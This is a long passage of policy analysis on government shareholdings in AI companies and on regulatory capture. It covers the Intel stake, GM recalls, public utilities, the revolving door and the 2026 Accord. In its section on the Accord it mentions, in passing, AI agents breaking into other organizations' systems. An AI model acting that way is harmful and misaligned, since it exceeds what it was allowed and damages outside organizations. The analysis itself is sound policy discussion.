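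The last of these changes is the most relevant to AI. When the government signed the deal, it gave up obligations it could have enforced in exchange for shares. An AI company could likewise offer shares in return for a weaker law. The leniency would be part of the original deal, so officials wouldn't have to become more lenient over time.

Intel described the government's ownership as "passive", with no board seat and no right to information. Yet the company has ties to the government that don't require a shareholder's vote. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, now travels to Washington about once a month to meet Commerce officials, and its finance chief briefs one of them every quarter, according to a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Long Yue on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. In December 2025, Intel also announced that a Trump economic adviser would lead its government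 affairs unit, according to Modern Diplomacy's *How Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Won Trump’s Backing* (2025).

The government has also helped Intel find customers. In the summer of 2025, while Apple was seeking relief from a proposed 100% tariff on imported semiconductors, the White House pressed it to use Intel's factories, according to MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026). Trump praised Intel in a meeting with Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and mentioned that the stake had earned the government "tens of billions of dollars", according to Wccftech. The sum is plausible. Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion when the government acquired them, and Intel's share price had roughly quadrupled by June 2026, which would make the whole stake worth about $44 billion.

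The shares don't explain all of this help. The administration wanted more chips made in America before it owned any of Intel, and some of the talks with Apple took place before the deal. Intel also reportedly charged a quarter less than its Taiwanese rival TSMC, so Apple had a commercial reason to buy. But the president did mention the government's profit while promoting the company, as one would expect of an official who can see the share price.

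There is no clear public example of the Commerce Department sparing Intel from a rule because the government owns shares in the company. But a 10% fall in Intel's share price would now cost the government about $4.4 billion, almost the same as in the OpenAI example, so its future decisions on Intel's exports will be worth watching.

### General Motors and car safety

The government once owned far more of General Motors. It put nearly $50 billion into the carmaker during the financial crisis for a stake of roughly 60%, and lost about $10 billion by the time it had sold its shares, Fortune reported. The Treasury held the shares from 2009 to December 2013, while an agency in a different department, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, was responsible for car safety.

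The clearest accusation of leniency concerned the Chevrolet Volt, GM's plug-in hybrid. The agency crash-tested one in May 2011, and about three weeks later its battery caught fire. The public didn't learn of this until November. House Republicans suspected the administration of protecting a company it partly owned. The agency's head, David Strickland, denied this and said his engineers needed time to find out what had happened. The agency closed its investigation in January 2012 without finding a defect. The delay looks long, but no evidence emerged that anyone ordered it because of the government's shares.

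GM began recalling cars for a much deadlier defect in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares. In some cars, the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM's own compensation fund eventually linked 124 deaths to the defect. The safety agency fined GM $35 million in May 2014, the most the law then allowed.

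Government ownership is a poor explanation for the delay, although the timing is suspicious. The agency's staff discussed the airbag failures in 2007, before the government owned any of GM, and the agency decided not to investigate. It made the same choice in 2010, when the government was the majority owner. GM had also withheld information about the defect, and the Transportation Department's inspector general later criticized the agency's weak data analysis and training. Given these problems, the agency might have failed to act even if the government had never owned shares.

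GM's history therefore neither proves nor rules out softer enforcement. A better test would compare how soon the agency opened investigations after similar complaints about GM and its rivals, before, during and after the government's ownership. The agency fined Toyota about $49 million in 2010 over late recalls, but Toyota was recalling millions of cars at the time, so comparing GM with Toyota alone would prove little.

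There is better evidence that politicians interfered in GM's business. In June 2009 the company planned to close a parts warehouse in Norton, Massachusetts. Barney Frank, the local congressman, chaired the House committee that oversaw the financial rescue. After he spoke to GM's chief executive, GM kept the warehouse open for more than a year longer.

*The Shareholder's Brake*, a scenarica commentary, argues that earlier government stakes caused few conflicts because regulators and shareholders both wanted a healthy bank or carmaker, and that AI is different. The argument is fair for banks, since a rule that prevents a bank failure can also protect its owners. It is less convincing for carmakers, because a recall costs the owners money immediately. AI safety rules can also cost shareholders money immediately by delaying a release, though the rules may save them from a disaster later.

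### Power plants and water utilities owned by the public

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared thousands of public and private facilities under the same environmental laws. The two political scientists expected public facilities to break the rules more often, because a private company can often pass the cost of cleaner equipment on to customers, while the manager of a public utility has to persuade politicians to raise rates. Fines also work less well on public bodies, because taxpayers or customers ultimately pay them. And a regulator can't realistically close a town's only water supplier.

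The study used Clean Air Act records from 2000 to 2011 for 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals, and Safe Drinking Water Act records from 2010 to 2013 for 4,277 water utilities. Government bodies owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. The comparisons adjusted for differences such as facility size, earlier violations, and the income and ethnic makeup of the local population.

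| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the air rules | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent breach of the air rules | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results properly | 29% more | Yes |
| Punitive action after an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
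| Financial penalty after an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Public facilities clearly broke the rules more often. The evidence that regulators treated them more gently is weaker, because two of the three differences in enforcement could easily be due to chance. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, public ownership no longer had a statistically significant effect on compliance, perhaps because the facilities were too varied to compare well. Public and private utilities may also differ in ways the data don't record, such as the age of their pipes. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky cautioned against treating the results as a simple argument for privatization.

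A public water utility is a poor model for a private company in which the government owns 5%. OpenAI's managers wouldn't need a city council's permission to spend more on testing, and private investors would still bear most of any fine. If the government fined the company $1 billion, the public would bear about $50 million of it through its shares. With a 50% stake, the public would bear $500 million, so the fine would partly move public money from one account to another. Konisky and Teodoro's argument about fines therefore applies much better to Sanders's plan than to Altman's.

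Another of their explanations is that a regulator may hesitate to punish a body that provides a service the government needs. This could apply even if the government owned no shares. If federal agencies came to depend on ChatGPT, officials might be reluctant to take a dangerous model offline. The nearly free licences that AI companies gave federal agencies in 2025 could therefore weaken regulation more than a small stake would.

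### Separating the owner from the regulator

Tech Policy Press argues that a government can't credibly be an AI company's shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority "without clear institutional firewalls". The standard advice comes from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its guidelines on state-owned enterprises recommend clearly separating the state's role as owner from its role as regulator. The guidelines mainly concern companies that states control, but the principle also makes sense for a small stake, and it would rule out giving shares in AI companies to the Commerce Department.

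GM's shares and its safety regulator were already in different departments, but suspicions about the Volt persisted because both departments answered to the same president. An independent agency offers more protection, though less than it once did. In 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, despite a law that let presidents remove them only for misconduct or neglect. A statute with published tests for blocking a model would also help, because it would leave officials less discretion to protect the share price.

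Non-voting shares are a reasonable protection against political interference because they prevent the government from controlling a company through shareholder votes, although an official can still telephone the chief executive. They do nothing about lenient regulation, because they lose as much value as voting shares when a rule reduces profits.

A diversified fund would reduce the financial conflict much more. Suppose the government sold its $42.6 billion stake in OpenAI and spread the money across many companies, including 1% in OpenAI. A rule that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would cost the fund about $43 million instead of $4.26 billion. The fund would also lose money if an AI-driven cyberattack damaged the other companies it owned, so its interests would be closer to the public's. Norway's oil fund works roughly like this. It owns small stakes in thousands of companies, all outside Norway,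 and may not hold more than 10% of any company's voting shares.

Selling the OpenAI shares would take time, though. The Intel agreement barred the Commerce Department from transferring its shares for a year, and AI companies would probably ask for a similar restriction. Politicians might also find it hard to sell shares they had presented as the public's stake in the AI boom. The government could reduce both problems by committing to a schedule of sales when it accepted the shares, which would also give officials less opportunity to time a sale around a regulatory decision.

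A cash levy would raise money for the government without giving it shareholder votes or a reason to protect the share price. A levy of 1% on AI revenue, for example, would bring in $200 million a year from a company with $20 billion in revenue, even if it made no profit. But a levy can still give the government a financial reason to regulate less. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licences. The government therefore earns more when it allows more exports, including exports it might otherwise block for security reasons. A levy on all of a company's revenue would have a weaker effect, because no single licence would bring in much extra money.

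Whichever of these the government chose, it could publish a record of every contact between an AI company and the officials who manage its shares or regulate it, with the date, the people present and the subject. Officials could still avoid this with an unrecorded call, and some security discussions would have to stay secret for a time. But without published records, the public finds out about these contacts largely by luck. It learned about Intel's regular briefings from a newspaper, and about Shapiro's warning only because a shareholder sued.

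## Have AI companies captured their regulators?

Officials may favour an industry even when the government owns no part of it. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but most later writing on capture starts from it.

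One of Stigler's examples was the American quota on imported oil. It raised what buyers paid for petroleum products by about $5 billion a year, although the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Spread over roughly 200 million people, the quota cost about $25 each. Few people would campaign over $25, but a refiner with millions at stake would hire a lobbyist. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups organize more easily than large ones. Producers can also offer politicians campaign money and jobs after they leave office.

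Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to them. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck that served only one railway station could carry 14,000 pounds, but one that served two or more, and so competed with the railway, could carry only 7,000. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railways mostly carried long-distance freight. They were also looser where the roads were better, so concern for the roads probably mattered too. A sympathetic critic in ProMarket thinks Stigler overclaimed by treating regulation for the industry's benefit as the general rule.

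Stigler's theory fits AI fairly well. A few developers have billions of dollars at stake, while the risk of an AI catastrophe is spread over everybody, and Congress has not yet passed a law about it. A data centre's noise and electricity costs fall on one area, so the residents can organize. They won nearly every local vote on data centres in November 2026.

### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars have been too quick to find capture. Stigler advised researchers to infer a law's real purpose from who gained by it. But every regulation benefits somebody, so a researcher who follows this advice can find apparent evidence of capture in any of them.

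Carpenter and Moss set a higher standard. A researcher has to describe the public interest in a way that others could disprove, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. The researcher also needs evidence that the industry intended this shift and pursued it effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. One bad decision isn't enough, because their definition requires that this happen "consistently or repeatedly".

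In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president in a letter not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Historians have often quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss apply a stricter standard. They reply that it proves only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected the commission to do. A leaked email in which an AI executive predicted that an agency would be harmless would be weak evidence of capture for the same reason.

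New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition "exceptionally demanding". Even Carpenter and Moss's best American example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, doesn't fully meet it. The board let no new trunk airline start between 1938 and the time Stigler wrote, but the proof that the airlines caused this is incomplete. A case may therefore fail the test because documents are missing, even if the industry did capture its regulator.

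Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a rule on testing AI models costs $2 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm. If lobbyists weaken it so that it prevents only $5 billion of harm at the same cost, the public still gains $3 billion, and Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture. If the weakened rule prevents only $1 billion of harm, the public would be better off without it, and the capture is strong. Carpenter and Moss suspect that most, perhaps all, regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer.

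Stigler worried mainly about industries that seek regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss describe another kind of capture, "corrosive capture", in which an industry gets rules weakened or removed. One of their examples is federal preemption. In the 1990s and early 2000s, federal banking regulators declared that state mortgage laws didn't apply to national banks. Most accusations against AI companies are of this kind. If the accusations are right, the remedy is stronger rules, whereas Stigler's followers usually recommend abolishing captured rules.

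### What researchers have found in AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. The experts worked in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The table lists the channels of influence the experts named most often.

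| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings and host dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence research through money, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts about their models, or release only flattering ones | 9 |
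| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Pay for articles, host events with news outlets and befriend journalists | 7 |

These numbers measure expert opinion, not capture itself. A channel that 15 experts named may be no more effective than one that seven named. The interviewer also showed the experts a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, and this probably made some answers more common. The sample wasn't random. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had.

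The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules or none. They named 14 goals for AI regulation, including preventing harm, encouraging innovation and protecting privacy. Anyone who applies Carpenter and Moss's test to AI will therefore have trouble getting others to agree on what the public interest is.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) defined 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to "playing victim", and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common argument against regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

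The 249 instances include exaggerating what AI can do and breaking existing laws, neither of which requires a regulator to do anything for the company, so they shouldn't all be read as cases of capture. Identifying a mechanism also took a lot of judgement. Before discussing their answers, the two people who read each article agreed completely on only 21 of the 100 articles and had no answers in common on 35.

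The choice of articles mattered even more. Lobbying came up in 40% of the 25 articles that researchers had shared in a private discussion group, but in only 3% of the 75 from Reuters' coverage around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how much capture there was or whether the mechanisms changed any policy. They still call regulatory capture an emergency, which is a stronger conclusion than their counts can support.

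The evidence is better on how agencies respond to businesses in general. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2006 study by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, who compared more than 30 federal rules with almost 1,700 comments on the drafts. They found that agencies tended to change the final rules in the direction businesses wanted, but not in the direction others wanted. Businesses may simply have sent more useful comments. Even then, the public could lose, because consumer groups can rarely pay for the same analysis.

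### Officials depend on the companies' knowledge

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognize how little they know about AI ask the dominant companies for help, and that these companies have a stake in the advice they give. Aviation and drug regulators have this problem too, but an outside laboratory can buy a medicine and analyse it, while an unreleased frontier model exists only on its developer's computers.

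In the United States, the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI get early access to models mainly because companies agree to give it. A company that dislikes a report could offer less time or an older version next time, and the testers know this when they write the report. After the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic also promised the government computing power for its tests. That makes better tests possible, but it makes the testers rely for equipment on a company they test. A law requiring access would remove much of the problem.

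Companies can also use their expertise to steer debate toward technical details. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight "in the . . . technical weeds", where they have more data than anyone else. Suppose Congress is debating whether to allow anyone to release a model that can write cyberattacks. If the discussion turns to which of six benchmarks best measures that ability, company engineers will dominate it, and groups representing hospitals or local governments may stop attending. Officials also need the technical discussion, so this tactic is hard to distinguish from honest advice.

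Some outside experts whom officials might consult instead also depend on the industry. Universities often can't afford the computing power to study large models, so they get it through partnerships with developers. Birhane and colleagues note that technology companies are major sponsors of AI ethics conferences, including the two that published their study and the one by Wei and colleagues. The sponsorship evidently didn't keep critical papers out, but industry support may have a greater effect earlier, when researchers choose subjects for which a company will provide computing power.

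In 2023 Politico reported that Google and Microsoft helped fund fellowships that placed technical staff in Congress. One expert told Wei and colleagues that such staff make an office somewhat less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. This may be because the staff are biased towards the industry or because they notice when a proposal wouldn't work.

### The revolving door

People moved between AI companies, their investors and governments in both directions in 2025 and 2026.

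| Person | Move | Link to a frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Venture capitalist who became White House AI and cryptocurrency adviser in January 2025 | Kept technology investments while in the job |
| Scott Kupor | Managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz who became head of the federal personnel office in July 2025 | His old firm invests in OpenAI |
| Michael Kratsios | Scale AI executive who became White House science policy director in March 2025 | Scale sells training data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025 |
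| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, who joined Anthropic in 2025 | The institute had agreed to test Anthropic's models |
| Dina Powell McCormick | Official in Trump's first term who became president of Meta in January 2026 | Her husband is a Republican senator |
| Rishi Sunak | Former British prime minister who became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025 | Said he would give the pay to charity |

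Some people worked for an AI company and the government at the same time. In June 2025 the US Army made Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, and Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve. Their companies were seeking or winning military business.

Sacks's investments attracted the most criticism. He worked for the White House as a "special government employee", a status meant for temporary advisers, who can keep their private jobs. Ethics waivers let him take part in AI policy after he had sold some holdings, on the ground that the rest weren't substantial enough to affect his work. In November 2025 the *New York Times* counted 708 technology investments he still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman said he had followed the rules and that the job had cost him money. He may have followed the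 rules and still had a conflict of interest, since a waiver only makes the conflict lawful.

Kupor and Kratsios now deal directly with the frontier companies. Kupor is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, and both men attended the December meeting where the companies agreed on deadlines for the Accord, Stan reported. An official's former colleagues may find it easier to reach him. But Kratsios's career in the industry didn't stop his office from being one of the two that asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 in June.

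Research on other agencies suggests that the prospect of a private-sector job affects officials differently depending on their work. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to law firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers, by Ed deHaan and colleagues, found that those who later joined private firms had generally pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skills. An AI tester may likewise impress a future employer by finding a serious flaw, while an official who decides whether to act on the flaw might have more to gain by being lenient. There is no public evidence that Kelly favoured Anthropic while she ran the institute, and her job at Anthropic was to lead work on beneficial uses of AI, not to lobby.

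### Was the Accord a case of capture?

In September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into other organizations' systems, the White House settled for a voluntary Accord instead of binding review of new models. Critics could reasonably suspect regulatory capture, so the episode is a good case for applying Carpenter and Moss's test.

One account of the public interest is that someone independent of the developer should be able to stop the release of a model that can break into outside systems. Polls lend it some support, since most Americans want independent safety standards even if they slow development. It could be proved wrong if the Accord's auditors catch every serious flaw that government reviewers would have caught, because binding review would then only have added delay. The White House would give more weight to speed and to competition with China, but Carpenter and Moss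 ask a critic only to state and defend a position, not to convince everyone. This account therefore meets the first part of their test.

Showing that policy moved away from this interest is much harder. Trump's June executive order had already ruled out mandatory licensing, and there is no public sign that the White House was preparing a binding system in September. The Accord kept the existing voluntary tests and added some promises. The companies signed it as calls for tighter guardrails mounted, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Critics can therefore argue that policy stayed weaker than it should have been, but they can't name a stronger White House plan that the companies defeated.

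The best evidence concerns what the industry did. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg pitched the Accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) gives a slightly different version from one unnamed person, who said that Zuckerberg began thinking about the Accord during the dinner. In either version, the head of a company that the Accord covers had a large part in writing it, and the process took about a week. No consumer group or member of Congress is known to have had a similar chance to shape it.

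Zuckerberg's intentions are less clear. He may have wanted to prevent a law, to please the president, or to get his rivals to accept outside audits that he thought worthwhile. The text mentions possible future laws, which would be odd if he only wanted to prevent them, but it commits nobody to anything.

It is unclear whether Zuckerberg changed the White House's decision. Trump had favoured light regulation long before the dinner, and he presented the Accord as proof that an industry divided over safety could govern itself, Basu reported. He might well have chosen self-policing no matter who wrote the text. Zuckerberg's draft probably influenced what the companies promised more than whether the promises would be binding.

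The evidence so far establishes a defensible public interest and action by the industry, but not that policy changed, that the industry intended to harm the public interest, or that its action affected the decision. Zuckerberg's successive drafts and the options that White House staff gave the president are the most useful missing documents. The public can't request a president's records until five years after he leaves office, which means 2034 for Trump's. A congressional committee could ask Meta for its drafts much sooner, and the Democrats will control the committees from January.

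If those documents did reveal capture, its severity would depend on whether the Accord delays legislation. An Accord that leads to a few useful audits and delays no laws would still leave the public better off than no Accord. But if Congress puts off a law that would have prevented a disaster because of the Accord, the public would have been better off without it, and the capture would be strong.

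### Evidence against capture

A captured political system would not have produced so many laws that the industry disliked. Shaw reported that more than 100 AI bills became law in 38 states in 2025. Most concern matters such as deepfakes, privacy and automated hiring, which affect many businesses besides frontier developers. But California, New York and Illinois regulated frontier models directly, and the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. The companies got some of the state laws softened before they passed, which looks more like weak capture than control.

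The companies also lobby against each other. Stigler's refiners all wanted the import quota, but Anthropic funds a group that campaigns for stronger AI safeguards while OpenAI's president funds one that wants fewer. Legislators are better off hearing opposite claims from two expert companies than hearing from only one. But disagreement doesn't always help the public. When OpenAI and Anthropic differed over a Senate bill in 2026, the bill stalled, which suited any company that preferred no law.

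The administration's treatment of Anthropic is the most striking evidence against capture. In June 2026 it took one of the industry's best models off the market, which a government serving the whole industry would be unlikely to do. It might have done so to help Anthropic's competitors, but two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, even though OpenAI's president had made a large gift to Trump's main super PAC. Officials who simply served whichever company paid them most would probably not have made that request.

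Still, an official can be independent of the industry without serving the public. A president who restricts a company because he dislikes its chief executive is not captured, but he protects citizens no better than an official who does what the company asks.

Federal policy on frontier AI in 2026 looks weakly captured at most. The companies had far better access than anybody else, which probably got them milder commitments, but they couldn't stop the investigations, restrictions and state laws that hurt them.

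### Do safety rules protect the biggest companies?

Opponents of AI safety laws often argue that the laws themselves are the real capture. They say that large developers want strict rules because small competitors can't afford to follow them. Stigler would have taken this argument seriously, because he expected every industry with enough political power to try to keep new competitors out.

Useful safety rules can have this effect even if nobody intended it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective much more easily than small ones, and the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010 led many smaller banks to close or sell. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, neither effect is evidence of capture unless the large companies worked for it at the public's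 expense.

The usual reply is that AI safety laws exempt small companies. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million, and the Great American AI Act used a similar revenue limit. A $10 million audit would cost a company above the $500 million limit less than 2% of its revenue. Stigler himself noticed that politics tends to favour small firms. Under the oil quotas, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8%.

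An exemption based on revenue doesn't resolve every complaint about regulating open models, whose weights anybody can download. Once strangers have copies, even a rich developer can't comply with a rule that it must be able to shut the model down. If Meta stopped releasing models because of such a rule, small companies that build on them would suffer even though the law didn't cover them. Legislators can limit the duty to copies that the developer still controls. That would protect open models but leave the most dangerous copies outside the rule, a conflict between safety and openness that no size limit can settle.

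The large companies' behaviour doesn't fit the accusation very well. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the strictest of California's bills, which should have appealed to them if they wanted to keep competitors out. The use of AI policy against competitors came up in only three of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, and two of those three experts doubted that it was happening. One argued that regulatory costs are trivial compared with a billion-dollar training run. The other thought AI companies weren't yet selling enough to need protection, which was a better argument in early 2024 than it is now.

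The government's secret testing framework, which the leading developers saw in draft, is a better example of a rule that favours large companies. A published law with a size limit, even a stricter one, would be fairer to start-ups than this voluntary arrangement.

Groups other than AI companies might also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central agency would attract pressure from groups whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and health care providers. For instance, doctors might ask it to ban medical chatbots on safety grounds when they mainly feared losing patients. This is a good reason to give an agency a narrow task, such as preventing mass-casualty attacks and loss of control, since few professions would gain by distorting it.

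### Safeguards

Wei and colleagues' most urgent recommendation is to build expertise in government and civil society. Britain put £100 million into the team that became its AI Security Institute, while Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million for 2024. The British institute later published an unflattering account of how Anthropic's Mythos 5 behaved in its tests, so public testers can evidently criticize a company that gives them access. Pay is an obstacle in the United States, where most career officials can't earn more than about $200,000 a year and leading AI researchers earn many times that. Congress could allow higher salaries for a few dozen specialists for a tiny fraction of what the companies spend on lobbying.

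Outside evaluators could be paid from a common fund, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat were. Universities need a similar arrangement, such as a public computing centre where academics can study large models, so that they can criticize a developer without losing access to the equipment they use.

Cooling-off periods limit what officials may do after they leave government. American law generally bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for one year, and a few of the most senior for two, but it lets them advise a company on how to lobby that agency. Britain told Sunak not to lobby the government on behalf of his new employers for two years after he left office. The government would lose little from a longer ban on lobbying. A ban on working for AI companies at all would be a mistake for technical staff, because few good engineers would take a government job that kept them out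 of their profession for years. Neither ban would help with people who arrive from the industry, as Sacks did. They should have to sell their AI investments or stay out of decisions that affect them.

Publishing officials' meetings with lobbyists is easy but only moderately useful. Senior members of the European Commission already have to register such meetings, and one of Wei and colleagues' experts said that 77% of their meetings on AI in 2023 were with the industry. The register revealed this imbalance but didn't correct it. Another expert expected such disclosure to help only slightly. A register should at least cover dinners and phone calls, because one that didn't would have missed Zuckerberg's conversation with Trump.

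A funded advocate for the public would address the imbalance more directly. Many American states already have an office, usually funded by a small charge on utilities, that argues for consumers when an electric utility asks to raise its rates. A similar office for AI could hire engineers, comment on draft rules and challenge decisions in court, and its staff could have security clearance to see the evidence that officials keep secret. The companies would try to influence its budget and appointments too, so the law should set its funding for several years at a time.

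None of these measures would have had much effect on the Accord, because no agency made it. A public advocate needs a draft to comment on and a decision to appeal, and the Accord went from a dinner conversation to a signing ceremony in about a week. Congress could give the advocate a role by requiring the White House to publish any safety agreement with an AI company 30 days before it takes effect, with an exception for emergencies.
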